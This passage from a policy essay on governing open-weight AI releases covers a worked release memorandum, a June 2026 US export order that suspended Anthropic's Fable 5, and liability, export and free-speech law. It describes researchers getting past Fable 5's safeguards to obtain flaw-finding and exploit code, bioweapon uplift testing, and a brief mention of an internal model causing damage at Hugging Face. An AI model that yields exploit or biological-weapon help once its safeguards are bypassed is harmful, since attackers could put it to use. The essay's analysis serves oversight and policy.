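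If a year of testing would reveal the true risk, the company could wait and publish only if the risk is low. It would gain nothing in the first year but have a 50% chance of gaining $10 billion in the second, an expected gain of $5 billion. Waiting is better, even though publishing now has a positive expected value. If testing would reveal nothing, waiting is worth only $1 billion and the company should publish at once.

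With a fixed threshold, a company would not have to estimate the probability of disaster for every release. It might, for example, refuse to publish any model that raises the share of science graduates able to make influenza by at least 10 percentage points. Outsiders could use the results of a trial to check whether a model crosses the threshold, and executives would find the rule hard to argue with. Righetti thinks a model that crossed this threshold and could also help plan attacks would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which Righetti puts at $100 billion.

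A threshold still depends on a judgement about probability, because somebody had to decide that 10 points was too dangerous and 9 was not. The threshold also ignores benefits. Tse and colleagues make the cutoff less abrupt by varying the amount of testing. A model more capable than the best closed ones would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one far behind them would need only simple checks.

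For releases that could kill millions of people, a threshold set in advance seems the best of these rules, because estimates of the danger can be wrong by a factor of a hundred and the people making them often want to publish. Expected value works better below the threshold, where a mistake does less harm. Waiting makes sense whenever the company can name a test that would change its decision.

### A release memorandum for Heron

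Commey recommends that developers record the reasons for a release decision in a memorandum. The memorandum should give the period considered, the affected groups, each group's chance of access with and without release, the evidence, and the events that would reopen the decision. Here is a short example for Heron, with imaginary results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Publish Heron's weights now |
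| Decision | Offer hosted access with safeguards; let approved safety researchers examine the weights on company servers; decide again about publication within 12 months |
| Horizon | Two years, by which time the company expects better open models |
| Similar models | Three other developers could publish one and have not, so the company may be underestimating the danger |
| Company's own interest | Hosted access earns it $400 million a year more than publication would; the comparison below leaves this out |

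The next table gives each affected group's chance of having a comparable model within two years.

| Affected group | If the company withholds the weights | If it publishes them | Main effect of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small organisations and independent defenders | 55% | 85% | Private use, security work and lower prices |
| States and large criminal groups | 85% | 99% | Little change |
| Opportunistic criminals | 50% | 95% | More fraud and hacking |
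| Small groups seeking a biological weapon | 40% | 90% | A slightly higher chance of an epidemic |
| People who never use the model | Not applicable | Not applicable | Cheaper services, but exposure to all the harms |

The harms and benefits are in billions of dollars a year, compared with hosted access.

| Effect of publication | Range | Middle | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 9 to 21 | 15 | Use of earlier open models; little evidence on security benefits |
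| Ordinary misuse | 1 to 5 | 3 | Abuse of the hosted service, adjusted for the loss of monitoring |
| Epidemic risk | 2 to 20 | 11 | A trial with 500 science graduates, plus expert judgement about how many people would attempt an attack |
| Net effect | −16 to +18 | +1 | Combines all of the above |

In the trial, participants practised on a harmless virus. A version of Heron without refusals raised their success rate by 4 percentage points compared with the best open model. The margin of error puts the increase between 0 and 9 points, so Heron stays below the company's 10-point threshold, but possibly by only 1 point.

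Two senior employees disagree with the decision. The head of biosecurity thinks the eight-week trial gave participants too little time to learn to use Heron well, and opposes any publication until an outside laboratory has run a longer trial. The head of security research wants to publish now because volunteer software maintainers need the model and a rival will probably publish something similar within a year. The security head would accept the delay if maintainers got free hosted access within a month.

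The company will reopen the decision early if any of these things happens:

- Another developer publishes weights with similar biological abilities.
- The cost of running a comparable model falls by a factor of ten.
- Users regularly get past the safeguards on the hosted service.
- The company fails to give maintainers the access it promised.
- The longer trial produces a result.

Commey's list of triggers is similar to the first four. Tse and colleagues would also have the company repeat the affected tests after any material change to Heron's training, tools or form of release.

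The middle estimate is that publication would bring a net benefit of $1 billion a year, which is small compared with the range of −$16 billion to +$18 billion. The company waits because a longer trial could narrow the range for epidemic risk, which accounts for most of the possible loss. If nobody can run that trial, the company will have much less reason to wait and should decide on the evidence it already has.

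## Who has the final say over a release

The imaginary company behind Heron decided to wait, but it could have published the weights, and in most countries no official would have had clear power to stop it. In June 2026, however, the US government used a law written for exports to force a developer to withdraw two models three days after their launch.

### Developer, auditor or government

The simplest arrangement is to let the developer decide and make it pay for any harm the release causes. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, favours this. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI companies restrained by product liability, with no approval regime.

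European law is moving in that direction. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats AI systems as products. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a hospital that lost money to an extortionist could not. The directive also exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which would protect a hobbyist who publishes a model but probably not a company that does so to attract customers.

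Liability works better for ordinary harms than for a pandemic, which could cost far more than the developer owns.

A stricter arrangement leaves the decision with the developer but requires outsiders to check its work. OpenAI proposed a version of this in mid-2026, in which an evaluator examines the model but cannot block its deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A critical audit could still embarrass a company or alarm its investors if someone publishes it. The institute also says that most of what the plan needs does not exist yet, including definitions of the thresholds and organisations able to do the assessments.

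Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published a framework that would let the government "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). Amodei compared this to the way the US Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft. Developers would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies can't choose the most lenient one.

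Anthropic's framework would also let the government reverse a deployment that fails its tests. This works for a hosted model, but it would do little for open weights that people have already downloaded, so the government would have to block their release beforehand.

### The June 2026 export order

Two days after Anthropic's models came back, few people agreed on whether the government had needed to remove them. The dates are clear, though, and most of them are in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown.

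| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for government review of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign national uses either model; Anthropic shuts off both for everyone |
| 23 June | An American customer with staff in Canada sues the government |
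| 26 June | Commerce lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans' access too. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, describes a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order arrived.

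Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and sells access to its models, but it also develops its own models. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* cites an Axios report that officials had earlier tried and failed to stop Anthropic from releasing the models.

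Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later defended the order. S&P Global reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI does that kind of assessment.

The government's case is easy to understand because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A thorough bypass of Fable's safeguards would have given the public a hacking tool that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general use. A government can also have a hosted model switched off before arguing about whether it should be.

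Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company had warned at launch that no developer could make a model's safeguards perfect. It argued that if a finding like this justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new models.

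Anthropic later tested the claim that the bypass was dangerous. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. If those results are right, the bypass added almost no risk. But the results come from the company whose product was off the market, and they don't show what a more determined attacker might have done with the same technique.

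Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That account is in tension with Kessler's defence. The order contained no details of the danger, so outsiders could judge little of the government's reasoning.

### The terms of return

Anthropic got its models back partly by adding a classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks a larger number of harmless requests during routine programming. After the return, some users complained that Fable 5 also refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

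Anthropic also promised government testers early access to later models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them. It will assign staff to help with the tests, set aside computing power for government research, and tell officials quickly about serious bypasses of safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune.

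Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for judging bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each one on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily people can find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two. A scale like this would have helped on 12 June, when the company and the government had no agreed way to rate the problem's severity.

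The order also affected other developers. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Three weeks later, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials were choosing which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. That was formally true, because the June executive order created a voluntary scheme, but a company that had just watched a competitor lose its best product overnight would think hard before declining a request.

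Critics told Reuters that the choice of "trusted" organisations was unfair and opaque. Anthropic's objection was narrower, as it still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute, with a transparent process and technical evidence. This is the better standard. An emergency order could meet most of it if officials had to show the company their evidence at once and justify the order to a court within days.

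### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department relied on two powers. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave that worry a factual basis, but found no precedent for using it to restrict every foreigner.

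More fundamentally, it is unclear whether anyone exported anything. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as an export to that person's country. But Fable 5's users send text to a server and get text back, without receiving the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the technology. The Commerce Department had itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was generally not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power.

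The government could answer that access lets foreign companies copy a model's abilities through distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States don't cover that version. In the past, sharing something has not counted as a release just because the recipient could extract the technology from it with a lot of work.

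Handing over weights is different, because the weights are the technology. But the export rules also exempt software that its owner has made widely available, so a developer that publishes its weights may fall outside them. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule controlled the export of certain closed weights but explicitly excluded published ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May.

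American export law therefore applies most clearly to a developer that sends its weights privately to one foreign customer, and least clearly to one that publishes them. A government trying to prevent misuse would want nearly the opposite. The courts may not clarify the law soon, because the Commerce Department lifted the order a week after the customer sued.

### What developers must do at release

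Most laws on AI releases require developers to disclose information or assess risks, but leave the decision to release to them. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) compares the rules in the United States, the EU and China. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) give more detail on the state laws.

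| Rule | Before or at release | After release | Official power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Developers can offer closed models for review | Nothing | None |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework; report on each new model | Incident reports within 15 days | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | None |
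| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027 | Safety framework | Incident reports; yearly independent audits from 2028 | None |
| EU AI Act, for models with "systemic risk" | Risk assessment and adversarial testing | Incident reports | Orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| China's generative AI rules | Security assessment and official filing for public services | Fines, suspension or blacklisting | Yes, for public services |

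The three state laws apply mainly to large developers, whether or not they publish weights. SB 53, for instance, counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deploying it. A developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined, but the maximum is $1 million per violation under SB 53 and $1 million for a first violation in New York, far less than the cost of training a leading model.

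Illinois comes closest to letting the developer decide under audit. An annual audit will usually examine releases after they happen, so it can improve how a company handles its next model but can't recall weights that have already been released.

The EU's rules are more demanding. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, even if the weights are public. Developers of smaller open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork required for closed models.

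The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the market. They can launch without waiting for the office to approve the report. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict or recall a model. A recall would end a hosted service in Europe, but it wouldn't remove open weights that people had already downloaded.

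China has the strongest check before launch. A company must pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration before offering a service to the Chinese public. More than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, so prior review has not stopped Chinese companies from moving quickly. But much of the process concerns what a chatbot may tell the public, including on politics, so passing it is weak evidence that a model is hard for hackers to misuse. The requirements also apply to public services, so it is unclear what a company must do if it only uploads a model for people abroad to download.

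Beijing may close that gap. *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that officials were weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) described possible export restrictions that would cover open weights. Moonshot and Z.AI both still published weights in the following weeks.

### The fight over Chinese open models

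K3's launch also revived an old argument in Washington. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials had considered four measures in 2025:

- putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, which restricts American trade with named foreign organisations
- a security warning from the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office
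- an executive order allowing US companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- rules against Chinese open models under the government's powers to protect supply chains

Officials who disliked regulation blocked all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and a ban was gaining support again. Sacks objected that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Senior officials, including the Treasury and Commerce secretaries, then debated sanctions and trade bans for weeks, *The New York Times* reported. They backed off for now after Silicon Valley resisted, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The industry letter on open weights was part of that resistance.

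The White House's August framework for reviewing new models covers closed models that companies submit voluntarily and does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By October, the government had not put any developer of Chinese open models on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government was relying on procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors.

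A ban would have been difficult to enforce because, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out, companies can keep and run the files themselves. The Entity List is also an awkward tool, since it mainly restricts what Americans send to a listed company, while downloading a file brings something in. A listing would probably work by scaring American businesses away. The supply-chain rules fit better because they are meant to control foreign technology coming into the country.

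Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For the largest models, the obvious chokepoint is computing power. Most American businesses that want K3 will rent it from cloud companies, which a government can regulate. Regulating them would not stop a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre, and it would do little about GLM-5.3, which needs only about three chips.

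The ban's opponents disagree about what should replace it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring every model, open or closed, American or Chinese, to pass safety tests before entering the US market. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban "a terrible idea" but says there is no reason to exempt open models from rules on reducing risk. Another contributor to Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would leave governments, universities and start-ups abroad to build on Chinese models. Many developers already build on them. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open models handled about 61% of the traffic among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. In late 2024, they handled under 2% of all OpenRouter traffic.

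Testing every model is the most consistent of these policies, and it would end the government's odd practice of reviewing only the models that their developers can switch off. But Amodei's objection to a ban also applies to testing, because criminals would keep using a model that failed. The tests would reduce misuse only if a company like Moonshot wanted American customers enough to make its model safer before publishing it.

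### Whether weights are speech

An American law against publishing weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that forbid publication in advance.

The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department for permission to share it. Officials refused to let him share either the source code or the academic paper describing it. According to a contributor to Lawfare, a website on national security law, a federal court held that both were speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

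That contributor argues against extending the ruling into a general right to distribute weights. Programmers write source code in a language other people can read and use it to explain ideas to each other, but nobody can read weights that way. A different Lawfare contributor replies that language models have a claim to be "pure speech", because developers make them out of human expression and use them to produce more of it.

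Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. If they are right, the government could more easily stop a company from publishing a model than from publishing the paper that describes it. But they also treat a restriction on open release or API access as a form of prior restraint, so a court might strike down a badly designed licensing law even if it agreed that weights are not protected.

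Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, suggests building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide within a short, fixed time, go to court to make a ban final, and prove that the film was unprotected. A law on weights could include the same three requirements. A developer with a harmless model would then be delayed by a few weeks at most, while officials with real evidence of danger could still block a release.

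### Amodei's November proposal

By November 2026 Amodei wanted the government to be able to step in before a model exists, though he opposes a general pause. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls this wait a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself and notes that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally.

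Controlling training would close two gaps in laws about releases. It would cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. It would also treat open and closed developers alike, because neither has any weights to publish until training is over. But officials would have to judge a model that nobody can test yet, based on its predecessor's results and on partly trained versions. They would probably block some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones.

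Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Large developers would be able to afford compliance more easily than small rivals, and they would have the most influence over officials who depend on them for expertise. Sacks had told Anthropic and OpenAI in September that they could slow down on their own, without asking for anything in return.

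The charge has some merit, but a wait after each big advance would set back the leading company most, and an exemption for weaker models, like the one Amodei proposed in July, would cover most start-ups. Sacks's alternative has the problem Anthropic raised in February, that careless rivals would not slow down too.

The June order is evidence for both sides. Anthropic had asked for the government to have the power to block releases and was the first company harmed by such a power, which is hard to explain as a scheme for its own benefit. Yet the order followed a report by another AI developer, and officials then chose which organisations could regain access to the model. Companies could use a permanent power in the same way, to delay a rival's product or get early access to it. Published thresholds, independently assigned evaluators and a quick appeal to a court would make this harder. So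 would a rule that officials must disclose any complaint from a competitor.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that by the end of the year California had unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories. In Congress, the Democratic representative Lori Trahan had updated the FRONTIER Act, which would set a national minimum that states could exceed and add self-improving AI to the catastrophic risks it covers. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Trump can veto what they pass.
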